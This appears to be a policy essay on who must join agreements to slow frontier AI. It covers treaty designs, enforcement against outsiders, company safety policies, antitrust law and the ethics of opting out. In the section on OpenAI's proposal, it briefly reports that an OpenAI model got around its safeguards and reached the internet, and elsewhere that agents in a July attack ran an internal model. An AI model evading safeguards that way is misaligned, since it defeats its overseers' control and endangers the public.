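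The benefits of joining are less certain than the penalties for staying out. MIRI's draft would let members use the coalition's computing clusters, but it would initially also let outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. Members could withdraw that access later, but until they did, an outsider that only wanted to run existing models would gain little by joining.

### Penalties that deter cheating can also deter joining

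Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant controls for AI chips, model when two rival blocs would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0. A race leads to a catastrophe, also worth 0, with probability *d*. The bloc that breaks the agreement first has a probability *p* of winning if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it doesn't pay if

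*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, both blocs keep the agreement as long as the first to break it would have less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. This assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead, the threshold falls to 61 per cent.

The same formula shows why a leader may refuse to join. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the leader expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race and only 1 from the agreement. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent rather than 10, since racing would then be worth 0.96. The weaker bloc could also offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08. The lower the leader's estimate of the risk, the larger those concessions would have to be.

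Stricter controls can make this worse. Aarne and Petrie compare chips that report how people use them with chips that refuse to do banned work. If chips refuse banned work, a government cannot simply decide to break the rules, but one that secretly found a way around the controls could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked. Fear of being left behind could keep states from signing. If chips only report, rivals can respond to a violation at once, though the agreement may then collapse suddenly.

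Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out penalties, which create a similar problem. Suppose membership is worth 1 to a country and cheating would gain it another 3. Members penalise some cheats, but also some honest countries, by mistake or because a rival abuses the rules. Penalties deter the country from cheating only if cheating would raise its expected loss from them by more than 3. It will join only if its expected loss from wrongful penalties is less than 1.

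| Cheats penalised | Honest members penalised | Deters cheating if the penalty is above | Joining is worthwhile if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 20% | 4.3 | 5 |

In the first row, a penalty of 8 or 9 stops cheats without keeping honest countries away. In the second, any penalty heavy enough to stop cheats also keeps honest countries away. In the third, a much lighter penalty works because more cheats are caught. Spending on inspection may therefore help an agreement more than harsher sanctions.

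Penalties can also discourage countries from joining if they apply only to members. If members would bomb a dangerous data centre whether or not its owner had joined, the threat gives no country a reason to stay outside. But under MIRI's withdrawal terms, a departing member has to give up its large chip clusters, while a country that never joined could probably keep the chips it had, although it could not easily replace them. A government that might want to leave one day therefore has a reason not to join, and that reason is strongest for countries with many chips, which are the ones MIRI most needs.

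Scher and colleagues list stronger barriers to leaving, including remote switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. That seems sensible, at least until both governments trust the inspections enough to believe nobody would use the switches without cause.

### Three other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let frontier development continue. Public AI safety institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to make its developer pause. The treaty is conditional on the level of risk rather than the number of member countries, but Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

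A country would give up less by joining this treaty than by joining MIRI's halt, because its companies could keep improving their models until an audit went badly. To attract other states, Scholefield and colleagues favour offering trade and a share in the benefits of AI. But members may have to pause just when a capable outsider could overtake them, and the proposal contains no comparable plan for stopping that outsider. It also relies heavily on audits, although Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

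Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest certifying countries instead of individual companies. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, an international organisation would check whether each country enforced common standards. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This resembles a climate club, and it depends most on large markets taking part. A small country's refusal would do the others little harm, but the trade penalty would be weak if the United States, China and the European Union all stayed out.

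No such organisation exists yet. The EU's AI Act similarly restricts market access by keeping out non-compliant AI systems, but its rules apply to products rather than the countries they come from. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave different groups of countries different access to advanced American chips. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before most of its requirements took effect. Both cases show that a large economy can set terms for outsiders by itself, though the second also shows that its government can change them quickly.

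Certification would put the most pressure on countries that want to sell AI abroad. It would do much less to restrain a government that wanted a powerful system for its military or intelligence services, particularly if it already had the chips.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Expecting this, states would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and combine it with controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

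This design needs at least two rivals that can see and disable each other's projects. It works best against a huge data centre and worst against a small or hidden project. Without agreed limits, each government also has to guess when a rival has gone too far. MIRI's draft uses the same threat but sets the limits in advance, which should make mistakes less likely. MIRI concedes that if members doubt they can stop an outsider's project, they may abandon the agreement and join the race.

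| Design | Who is indispensable | Who can stay outside | What restrains outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt on superintelligence** | The United States, China, the chip suppliers and countries with many chips | Countries with few chips and no part in making them | Lack of chips, then sanctions and force |
| **Conditional treaty** | The United States and China | Countries without frontier developers | Mainly trade and shared benefits |
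| **Certified countries** | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | Small markets that depend on trade | Limits on trade in AI |
| **Threatened sabotage** | Rivals able to see and disable each other's projects | Everyone else | Fear of attack |

### Coercing countries that never joined

An agreement looks less like a voluntary coalition the more it relies on force. A country that never signed MIRI's treaty could face sanctions, cyberattacks or bombing for something no treaty forbids it to do. The Executive Council would decide what counted as dangerous. Ordinary members would have little more say, because the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. Critics could fairly describe this as American and Chinese rule over everyone else's AI.

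Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten every country, so members would be acting in self-defence. The draft allows force only as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. Members would have to explain each attack publicly and stop once the danger ended, and they could not use an attack to change a government or take territory. The United States and China would also accept the ban on superintelligence themselves, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

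These limits make abuse less likely, but they don't settle whether an attack would be legal. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Bombing a laboratory because its work might become dangerous would require a very broad reading of that right. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but that promise wouldn't bind a non-member that came under attack.

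MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to dangerous projects, but the results there were mixed too. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, and MIRI thinks one such failure with superintelligence would be fatal. Sabotage and air strikes damaged Iran's programme, but Iranian lawmakers now cite the attacks as a reason to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Force can delay a project but also give other countries a reason to distrust inspectors.

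Chip controls are the best way to address the fear of war, because a country that cannot build a dangerous system gives nobody a reason to attack it. They would probably be enough for most countries, at least for some years. The hardest case is a nuclear-armed state that already has many chips. If a strike on its data centres carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, a government that put the danger of the project at 90 per cent might accept that risk, but a government that put the danger at 2 per cent would consider the strike more dangerous than the project.

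Governments will disagree about such estimates, and the draft lets any single member act on its own. This recreates the unilateralist's curse among the enforcers. Suppose ten members could each attack, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a deadly one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is 65 per cent. The Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards, and either the United States or China could block a finding against it.

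Requiring the Council's approval before any attack would remove most of this risk, but it would also let the United States or China protect a dangerous project in a friendly country.

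## What have AI companies and governments done when others would not join?

No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so nobody can observe how one would work if a capable country refused to join. But companies have already had to decide how careful to be when their rivals promise less, and governments have had to decide what to demand of companies that refuse to sign safety commitments.

### Promises that depend on rivals

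Frontier developers publish safety policies that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Several of these policies have let the developer take weaker precautions if its competitors are careless.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain stricter than the other developer's.

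Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 comes closer to the view that everyone must follow the same rules. It recommends some precautions for the whole industry because they protect society only if all the relevant developers take them. DeepMind's own use of these precautions may therefore depend on whether other developers adopt them too. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets it relax its own requirements only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

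Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause before 2026. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The earlier example of ten developers shows a problem with this reasoning. If a second developer drops its safety rules because of the first, the yearly risk of disaster rises from 2.9 to 4.7 per cent. If all ten have such a clause and use it, the risk returns to 18.3 per cent, even though each developer added less than two percentage points. The reasoning works better if the danger comes from a flaw in a method that everyone uses, because a second careless developer then adds no further risk.

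Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a commitment to pause training more powerful models temporarily if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's argument that some of its old commitments made sense only if other developers made them too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

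Making a pause depend on having a lead fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a racing rival holds back only if its lead is large enough. But if American developers are as close together as Amodei estimates, they may seldom meet such a condition.

The change also raised the question of what Anthropic had originally promised. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a staff member who had pushed for the change defended it, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The staff member accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader cited an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay development if its safeguards weren't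 ready. The reader found it odd to suppose that this description had silently included the words "unless other groups are not also delaying".

If developers face an assurance problem, a pledge is valuable partly because rivals rely on it. Rivals can rely less on a pledge that a company can withdraw when one of them misbehaves, but they also have a reason to behave, because they lose the company's restraint if they don't. This incentive works only if the companies can see what the others are doing and agree on what counts as a comparable safeguard. None of the policies names an independent judge to decide whether safeguards are comparable.

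### Three steps and three memberships

Amodei sorted the measures in his September 2026 essay by who would have to take part. A single company can let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access employees have. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress require companies in democratic countries to act together, sometimes with government support. Beyond that, democratic governments would have to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not think the steps had to come strictly in order, and Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

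He also wanted companies to start on shared standards before Congress acted, because AI develops faster than Congress legislates, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He expected the evaluators to make such standards easier to trust.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call to slow down but thought that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger that prompted the essay because, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack were running an internal OpenAI research model.

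Zuckerberg effectively declined the second step by answering that each company should see to its own safety. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down at all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

President Trump was sceptical too, but in September his administration agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel gives each government a way to warn the other but doesn't limit what either country's companies build. Amodei welcomed it but also urged the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. Those controls may protect American companies that slow down, but they also mean that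 if the Chinese government agreed to slow its own companies, it would be agreeing to stay behind.

### What Anthropic did alone, and what it asked of everyone

In the November sequel, Amodei rejected a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns outsiders. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. If he would not, then China's refusal to join is not the obstacle to a pause.

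Anthropic took several steps on its own, including delaying its next model by six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were moving too. Anthropic also trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

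Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. Safety work can go ahead in the meantime. For the industry as a whole, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

The slowdown from such a wait depends on how quickly a company moves from one model to the next. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the whole wait is added to the time between models. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models.

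| Days between models without a wait | Fewer models per year with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **120** | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| **30** | 32% | 67% | 75% |

A fixed wait therefore restrains a company most when AI has already made its research very fast. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

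The wait Anthropic imposed on itself was less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants for everyone. This could be because it would wait longer only if assured that others would too, or because it wanted to look cautious without giving up much. We can't tell which from the lengths of the waits alone.

Amodei also proposed that federal law require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. He considered limiting the overall pace by capping the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, but he preferred to stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until its safety measures had caught up. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a regulator would decide which companies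 qualify.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI also wanted common standards, so that companies that took more time over safety would not lose out to faster competitors. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and that OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively. UA.News points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

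### Why competitors cannot simply agree

If four of the leading American companies agreed to slow down together and left the others out, they might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

The law firm Holland & Knight explains that American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. Some kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts do not consider whether they had any benefits. For other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly resembles a limit on output. If a court saw it as nothing more than that, the firm thinks a safety justification would probably not save it.

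In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. It rejected the society's argument that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. AI companies now make a similar argument, that haste leads to dangerous models.

A court might also suspect the companies' motives. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would benefit the companies financially, according to UA.News. A group of firms that jointly spend less on improving their products looks rather like a cartel, the kind of group whose stability economists first studied.

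Companies can cooperate in ways that reduce their antitrust risk. Holland & Knight suggests that courts would be more lenient with companies that invested jointly in safety research but set their development schedules independently. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects qualifying joint ventures, mainly by guaranteeing that courts judge them under the rule of reason and by limiting the damages they might owe. Companies can also cooperate on measurement. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

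None of this clearly permits a joint limit on pace. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a limit would be legal, and Amodei has raised the possibility of government mediation or antitrust waivers. This antitrust obstacle affects a voluntary group that includes most of the industry, which is what the coalition view needs, but not a company that slows down by itself or companies that all obey the same statute. A capable holdout might even help the members' case under the rule of reason, since customers would still have another supplier, but it would not help if a court considered the agreement illegal per se.

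### Two voluntary texts and their absentees

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, avoids the problem of holdouts by setting no limit on the pace of AI development. The six companies that signed it are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

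The six do not include Microsoft, Amazon, or any Chinese or European developer. Nobody seems to have treated their absence as a reason not to sign, since a signatory gives up very little by having an auditor that a competitor lacks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected particularly to the copyright rules.

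Meta and xAI signed the American accord in full, perhaps partly because it is vague and carries no penalties. Barrett's models of treaties similarly suggest that an agreement cannot easily have many members and also demand a lot of them. An American company may also find it harder to refuse its own president than to refuse the European Commission.

### Laws for companies that never agreed

Meta's refusal matters less than it appears to, because the code is only one way of showing compliance with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to every company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission. Under the Act, the Commission could fine companies from August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover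 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU can therefore tolerate opt-outs from the code, because a company that opts out must still comply with the Act and only changes how it proves that it is careful. The White House cannot do the same with its accord, which has no law behind it, so a company that opts out escapes the duty altogether. The Act still has gaps. A company can keep a model out of Europe, and many duties begin only when it sells or releases the model, by which time it may have used the model internally for months.

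California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

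SB 53 covers a company whether or not it agrees, but the company still writes much of the framework it must follow, so two developers can comply with frameworks of very different strictness. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one it takes seriously. thezvi also doubts that regulators could easily stop a less willing company from gaming its risk reports. A $1 million fine is also very little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

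A federal law could impose stricter duties across the United States, or it could replace state laws with weaker ones. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. His critics point to the record of his company, Anthropic, in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI said that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe, Common Dreams reports. One of Anthropic's main lobbyists later promised to revise the draft, according to UA.News.

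Bullock liked the essay but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws. Amodei has said passing such a law will be one of his priorities. Anthropic's response to the next serious bill should be better evidence of its position than either statement.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal rules. It would bind every American developer, including those that don't believe the danger is real, but Congress cannot apply it to a laboratory in China. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a different objection to milder laws. They argue that because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, approving models case by case could give careless companies an official endorsement.

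### What outsiders can confirm

A rival deciding whether to match a company's restraint needs to know that the restraint is real. Anthropic's use of independent evaluators is the best attempt so far to show this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes six METR staff with company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can ask them to leave out customer data, legally privileged information and some details of its models' design.

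According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, other organisations get less access than METR, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a deletion. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators everything the promise implied, partly because full access would expose trade secrets.

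The six-week delay is harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The best external evidence is a legal document dated 26 October, before Anthropic's shares went on sale, which told investors that the company had put off training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, so the post accepts that something was postponed. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on time, including two new models on 9 November.

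| Measure | Whose consent it needed | State of the measure in early December 2026 | Evidence that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators inside Anthropic** | Anthropic and METR | Under way since October | METR can publish its own findings |
| **Anthropic's training delay** | Anthropic | Due to last until at least January | Statements by the company, one of them to investors |
| **14-day wait** | Anthropic | Announced as an experiment | Statements by the company |
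| **OpenAI's September pause** | OpenAI | Carried out, according to OpenAI | Statements by the company |
| **White House Accord** | Each signatory | Signed by six companies | Depends on the auditors |
| **Common limit on pace** | Several competitors, and probably Congress | Proposed | None to check |
| **Limits shared with China** | Both governments | Talks and an incident channel | None to check |

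Companies went ahead with the measures that needed only their own consent, even though rivals had not promised to do the same. This counts against the strongest version of the same-rules view, in which nobody holds back until everyone does. But the measures were brief or cheap. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, WPXI reported, although index funds also had to buy them that day. For the more demanding limits, companies have waited for other companies or for a law. Amodei published his two essays less than three months apart, which is too short a time to conclude that companies will never agree to such limits.

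METR's staff may be able to check whether Anthropic's training starts in January and whether anyone uses a new model too early. No outsider with comparable access has reported on OpenAI's pause, so Anthropic's rivals may soon know more about its restraint than Anthropic knows about theirs.

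## Is it wrong to opt out?

When Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, critics could have made two moral complaints: that it was free riding on companies that accepted a burden it rejected, and that it was exposing people to danger. An outsider can be guilty of one without the other, and some outsiders are guilty of neither.

### When enough others already cooperate

The simplest defence of an outsider is that its cooperation isn't needed:

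1. Enough others are holding back to prevent the disaster.
2. One more developer holding back would therefore change nothing.
3. Nobody has a duty to bear a cost that makes no difference to anyone.

In the earlier example, the danger disappears once eight of ten developers hold back, and each one that holds back gives up 4. If eight already do, a ninth would give up 4 and nobody would gain.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit accepts this reasoning for some cases. He imagines people who each pour a pint of water into a cart that will go to wounded men in the desert. Someone who arrives when the cart is full has no moral reason to add a pint, because it would only make another pint overflow.

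In another of Parfit's examples, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Parfit asks what difference each person's own choice would make. If five people are willing to help, one of them should leave and save ten other people elsewhere, because the remaining four can still save the miners. If only four are available, each should stay, even one who could save fifty people elsewhere, because the hundred miners would die if any of the four left. Dividing the credit equally gives the wrong answer in both cases. Each of five rescuers would be credited with 20 lives, so none would leave to save ten, and each of four would be credited with only 25, so one would leave to save fifty.

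By that test, a ninth developer might do more good outside the agreement, for instance by spending the 4 it saves on safety research that nobody else would fund. But this justifies opting out only if the developer has good reason to believe that the others are enough without it.

### Small chances of being decisive

Developers seldom know that. They can't be sure how many others will hold back, and nobody knows exactly how many are needed. A developer in this position has to consider the chance that its own choice will be decisive. If that chance is *q*, the total benefit to everyone is *B* and the cost is *c*, holding back does more good than harm on average when

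*q* × *B* > *c*.

Parfit applies this to voting. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would benefit them by an average of $6 each, the total benefit is $1.2 billion, and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of bringing it about is worth $12. Someone who would lose $10 worth of time by voting therefore has a reason to vote if she cares about other people, though not if she cares only about herself.

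The same calculation applies to the ten developers. Suppose each of the other nine holds back with the same probability, independently of the rest. The tenth is decisive only if exactly seven of them hold back. As before, each developer gains 10 if the danger disappears, so the ten together gain 100.

| Chance that each of the others holds back | Chance that the tenth is decisive | Average gain to itself | Average gain to all ten |
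|---|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| **50%** | 7.0% | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| **80%** | 30.2% | 3.0 | 30.2 |
| **95%** | 6.3% | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| **99%** | 0.3% | 0.03 | 0.3 |

A developer that cares only about itself would not hold back in any of these cases, because its average gain is always less than the 4 it gives up. A developer that gives the other nine as much weight as itself would hold back in the middle three cases. When the others are very likely or very unlikely to cooperate, its restraint is probably wasted.

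That changes if we count everyone else who would suffer in a disaster. Even in the last row, holding back is worthwhile if the total benefit of avoiding a disaster is above about 1,200, or 300 times what the developer gives up by doing so. A disaster that killed a small fraction of the world's population would do far more harm than that.

Parfit thinks we should never ignore a chance just because it is small when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance very often. In his example, engineers ignore any one-in-a-million daily risk that a part of a nuclear reactor will fail catastrophically. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such parts in each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days on average.

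But tiny chances of enormous benefits can seem to justify almost anything. A developer could claim that its restraint has a small chance of letting a dictatorship build superintelligence first, which would be equally disastrous. The calculation is useful only if we have some evidence for the probabilities on each side. Engineers can test a reactor part, but nobody has observed enough AI races to know how often one developer's restraint is decisive.

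### "Someone else would do it anyway"

An outsider may admit that its work is dangerous but say that the danger would exist anyway. That would be true in the earlier example where every developer uses the same flawed training method.

Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit defined the group that causes the harm as the smallest group of people who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently, so a bystander doesn't count as one of the killers.

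Parfit soon changed his mind. His unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) argues that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had reason to think that he was killing someone, which is enough to make his act wrong. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. The difficult case is when each was certain that the other would shoot and had done nothing to bring that about. Neither shot is then wrong if judged only by its expected results, although we may still blame the gunmen for their motives.

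Philosophers still disagree about which explanation is better. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson thinks that someone who judges acts by their consequences need not consider sets of acts. Eggleston thinks that Parfit's original view was right, but that it implies that merely taking part in something can matter morally.

The disagreement may matter little in practice for AI developers, because they are rarely in the difficult case. Parfit says in his draft that each person should stop if they would lose nothing by stopping and there is the slightest chance that enough others will stop too. A developer would lose something, so it has to weigh that loss against the chance that enough others will stop. But developers also influence that chance, because a company that races in response to its rivals gives them another reason to continue, much as the gunmen did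 when they agreed to shoot.

### Effects too small to notice

A developer may add so little to each person's danger that nobody could notice. In Parfit's best-known example on this point, a thousand torturers each press a button. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount none of them can feel, but together the presses leave them all in severe pain. Parfit argues that each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone.

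Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable. She has real cases in mind, such as the slight harms many people may have suffered after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal.

Risk is less puzzling than pain here, because a small chance of death can result in an actual death. Suppose a developer raises everyone's chance of dying next year by one in a million. Each person would have little reason to worry, but among eight billion people, 8,000 would die on average. If the danger comes from a single worldwide disaster, most likely nobody dies, but there is a small chance that a great many people do. In both cases, the developer cannot defend itself by pointing out how small the risk is to each person.

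### Fairness to those who hold back

Opting out may be unfair even when it makes no difference. H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that when people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. This right belongs to the people who kept the rules, so breaking the rules wrongs them in particular.

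In *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), John Rawls added conditions for when someone who has accepted a scheme's benefits has a duty to do her part. The scheme must be just, benefit its participants, and need the cooperation of nearly everyone. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. When these conditions hold, she can't excuse herself by saying that the scheme would survive without her, because the duty is meant for schemes that would survive one person's failure to contribute.

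Robert Nozick objected with an example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Your neighbours set up a public-address system and assign each adult a day to run it by playing records, reading the news or telling stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick argues that you don't have to give up your day, because you never agreed to the scheme and may value the day more than the entertainment. He concludes that people can't put others under an obligation simply by giving them a benefit and then asking for something in return.

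A frontier developer similarly can't decline the safety that its rivals' restraint produces, so benefiting from that safety doesn't show that the developer accepted anything.

George Klosko replies in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that some benefits create obligations even if nobody asked for them. These are goods that anyone needs for an acceptable life, such as national defence and protection from epidemics. The benefit must also outweigh the burden on the recipient, and the scheme must share burdens fairly. Protection from a global disaster easily meets the first condition, unlike music from a loudspeaker. A developer that wants to opt out would therefore have to argue that the protection is not real or that its share of the burden is too large.

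In *Moral Free Riding* (1995), Garrett Cullity argues that free riders act unfairly, even if the benefit isn't essential, because they give themselves a privilege they have no better claim to than anyone else. On his account, this doesn't make us liable for every unrequested favour. If an elf repairs your shoes overnight and leaves a bill, you needn't pay, because nearly everyone would be worse off if people could charge for favours in this way. A safety regime is different if almost everyone, including the outsider, is better off when all developers have to contribute.

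On the fairness argument, an outsider owes the share it would have paid as a member. Suppose nine companies spend $10 million each on shared safety tests whose results also protect a tenth. The tenth owes them $9 million, because each company would have paid that much if all ten had split the $90 million bill. It may owe less if the tests were designed for its competitors' products, but the fact that the others would have paid anyway doesn't cancel the debt.

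Parfit has doubts about applying fairness when a contribution truly makes no difference. He suggests that people dislike free riding because they dislike profiting at others' expense, and that withholding a contribution that would benefit nobody isn't at anyone's expense. In the example of the tests, however, the tenth company's refusal costs each of the others $1 million, even though it makes no difference to safety.

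### What if everyone did that?

People also object to opting out by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Philosophers call this universalization and associate it especially with Immanuel Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could will everyone to follow.

Whether opting out is wrong depends on how we describe the act. If every developer ignored safety limits, the result might be a disaster, but there would be none if every developer stayed outside an agreement whenever eight others had already made it effective, as long as they could tell when that was so. Parfit similarly argues that someone who withholds a contribution that would achieve nothing can consistently want everyone else to withhold theirs in the same circumstances.

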